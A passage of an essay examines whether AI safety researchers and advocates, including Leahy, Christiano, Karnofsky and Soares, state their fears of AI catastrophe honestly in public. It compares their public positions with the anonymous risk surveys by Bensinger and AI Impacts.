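Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, had made the same accusation more angrily the previous autumn. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that they kept hearing the same reasoning from safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but was infeasible, and that asking for it would make others take them less seriously, so they would ask for something feasible and be tactical about the rest. Leahy and Alfour called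 this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. In their view, many people in the field thought that AGI progress should already have stopped and that there was otherwise "more than a 10% chance we all die", yet were much louder in their support for responsible scaling policies, in which a company publicly commits to pause if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle.

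They singled out Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had helped develop such policies, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied under the essay that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often told people that catastrophe would be less likely if the world built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

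The evidence favours Christiano, who had stated his estimates publicly. That same month, Control AI, a campaign opposed to scaling policies, had a truck circling Parliament Square in London with a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, described the truck in his reply to the essay and complained that Control AI was anonymous. Its website then named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as director.

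Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought the essay attributed a belief to people who did not hold it. He wrote that many of those it criticised expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. He put his own estimate of doom at about 35%, but thought well-designed scaling policies enforced by a regulator could reduce it to under 5%. He also doubted that pausing the training of larger models would help much unless chip production stopped too. Someone with these views can be very frightened and still campaign sincerely for scaling policies. But Greenblatt agreed with Leahy and Alfour that people and organizations should state their views on the risk clearly.

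Some readers also objected to the word "lying." One, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the situation to a campaigner who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because it might pass. That is not dishonest unless the campaigner also denies wanting $20. The comparison seems right, and it provides a workable test. Supporting a second-best policy is a compromise, but it becomes deception if the advocate tells a legislator that the policy is all the danger requires while believing otherwise.

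Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, passed that test late. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), also from that October, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if someone developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had spent months promoting scaling policies, and published these views after several people told him it would help if he were explicit about a pause. He worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition. His public work had therefore been milder than his opinion, at least about the remedy, and some people evidently could not tell what he thought.

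Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in 2025 while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

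Soares also blamed timidity for the way politicians received SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Its drafters had not followed his advice to be explicit about extinction. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reporting requirements. He thought this mismatch made listeners suspicious, and he may be right, since critics of the AI companies also treat mild lobbying as a sign that the stated fears are insincere.

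His evidence that bluntness works came mainly from asking people to endorse the book. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He admitted that famous strangers mostly ignored him and that most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. That private praise is another small piece of evidence that public figures say less about AI danger than they think, although it may have been flattery.

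Commenters disagreed with him. One thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and that Washington had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Another put the risk closer to 25% and thought some ways of stopping AI would make things worse, so could not honestly say just "this is ridiculous and should stop". This commenter compared that slogan to Iranian leftists' confident demands that the Shah's regime end, when so much depended on how it ended. People who hold this view are being candid when they speak cautiously.

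The most revealing comment came from someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group. The commenter had first hoped to recruit people through other worries, such as copyright, and expected them to start worrying about extinction later. The group got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art, with "literally zero uptake". The commenter now believed the group should put the threat of extinction at the front of everything it did. This is one failed attempt against a survey of more than a thousand people, though it is easier to tell a pollster you are concerned than to join a protest. The comment is also a first-hand account of campaigners choosing to lead with something other than their main fear.

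Most of the testimony that people are more worried about AI than they say publicly comes from critics who want their colleagues to speak out more. Researchers may exaggerate their agreement when talking to Soares or Leahy, just as they may understate their concern to a senator. Still, these critics are describing conversations they took part in, and Karnofsky and the PauseAI commenter were describing themselves. Nobody has offered comparable testimony that safety advocates dismiss the danger in private.

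### What anonymous surveys add

Surveys that publish answers without names reduce the pressure to impress either audience. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) answered. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been.

| Reason for the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
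|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

People who thought the danger was negligible would not have given these answers unless they were trying to help the cause even when anonymous. But worried people may have been more likely to reply. If all 73 people who did not answer would have said 1%, the mean for the second question would fall from 40% to about 16%, which is still a very large risk. That is an extreme assumption about people who had chosen to work on the problem, so non-response alone cannot explain the high estimates.

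The answers support the extinction statement of 2023, since anyone who sees a 30% chance of losing most of the future's value would want preventing that to be a global priority. They fit less well with flat predictions that AI will kill everyone. But MIRI's prediction assumed that somebody builds misaligned superhuman systems, while Bensinger's respondents also had to allow for the chance that nobody would build them or that researchers would solve the problem first. His question also covered disasters short of extinction. The typical respondent gave a probability above the 10% that Leahy and Alfour mentioned, which supports their claim about how frightened the field was. Bensinger did not ask whether AI progress should stop, so his survey cannot support their claim about what people privately wanted.

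A much larger survey in late 2023 reached people with less reason to sound alarmed. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Most respondents did not work on safety, so their answers show that substantial fear of AI extended beyond people paid to work on AI safety, but not what safety organizations privately believe. The true median could be quite different, since about 85% of the researchers contacted did not answer.

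Both surveys are old, and the field has grown and changed since Bensinger's. Neither compared respondents' anonymous answers with their public statements. A new survey could test both accusations by asking safety researchers to estimate the risk and then say whether the risk they convey in public is higher, lower or about the same.
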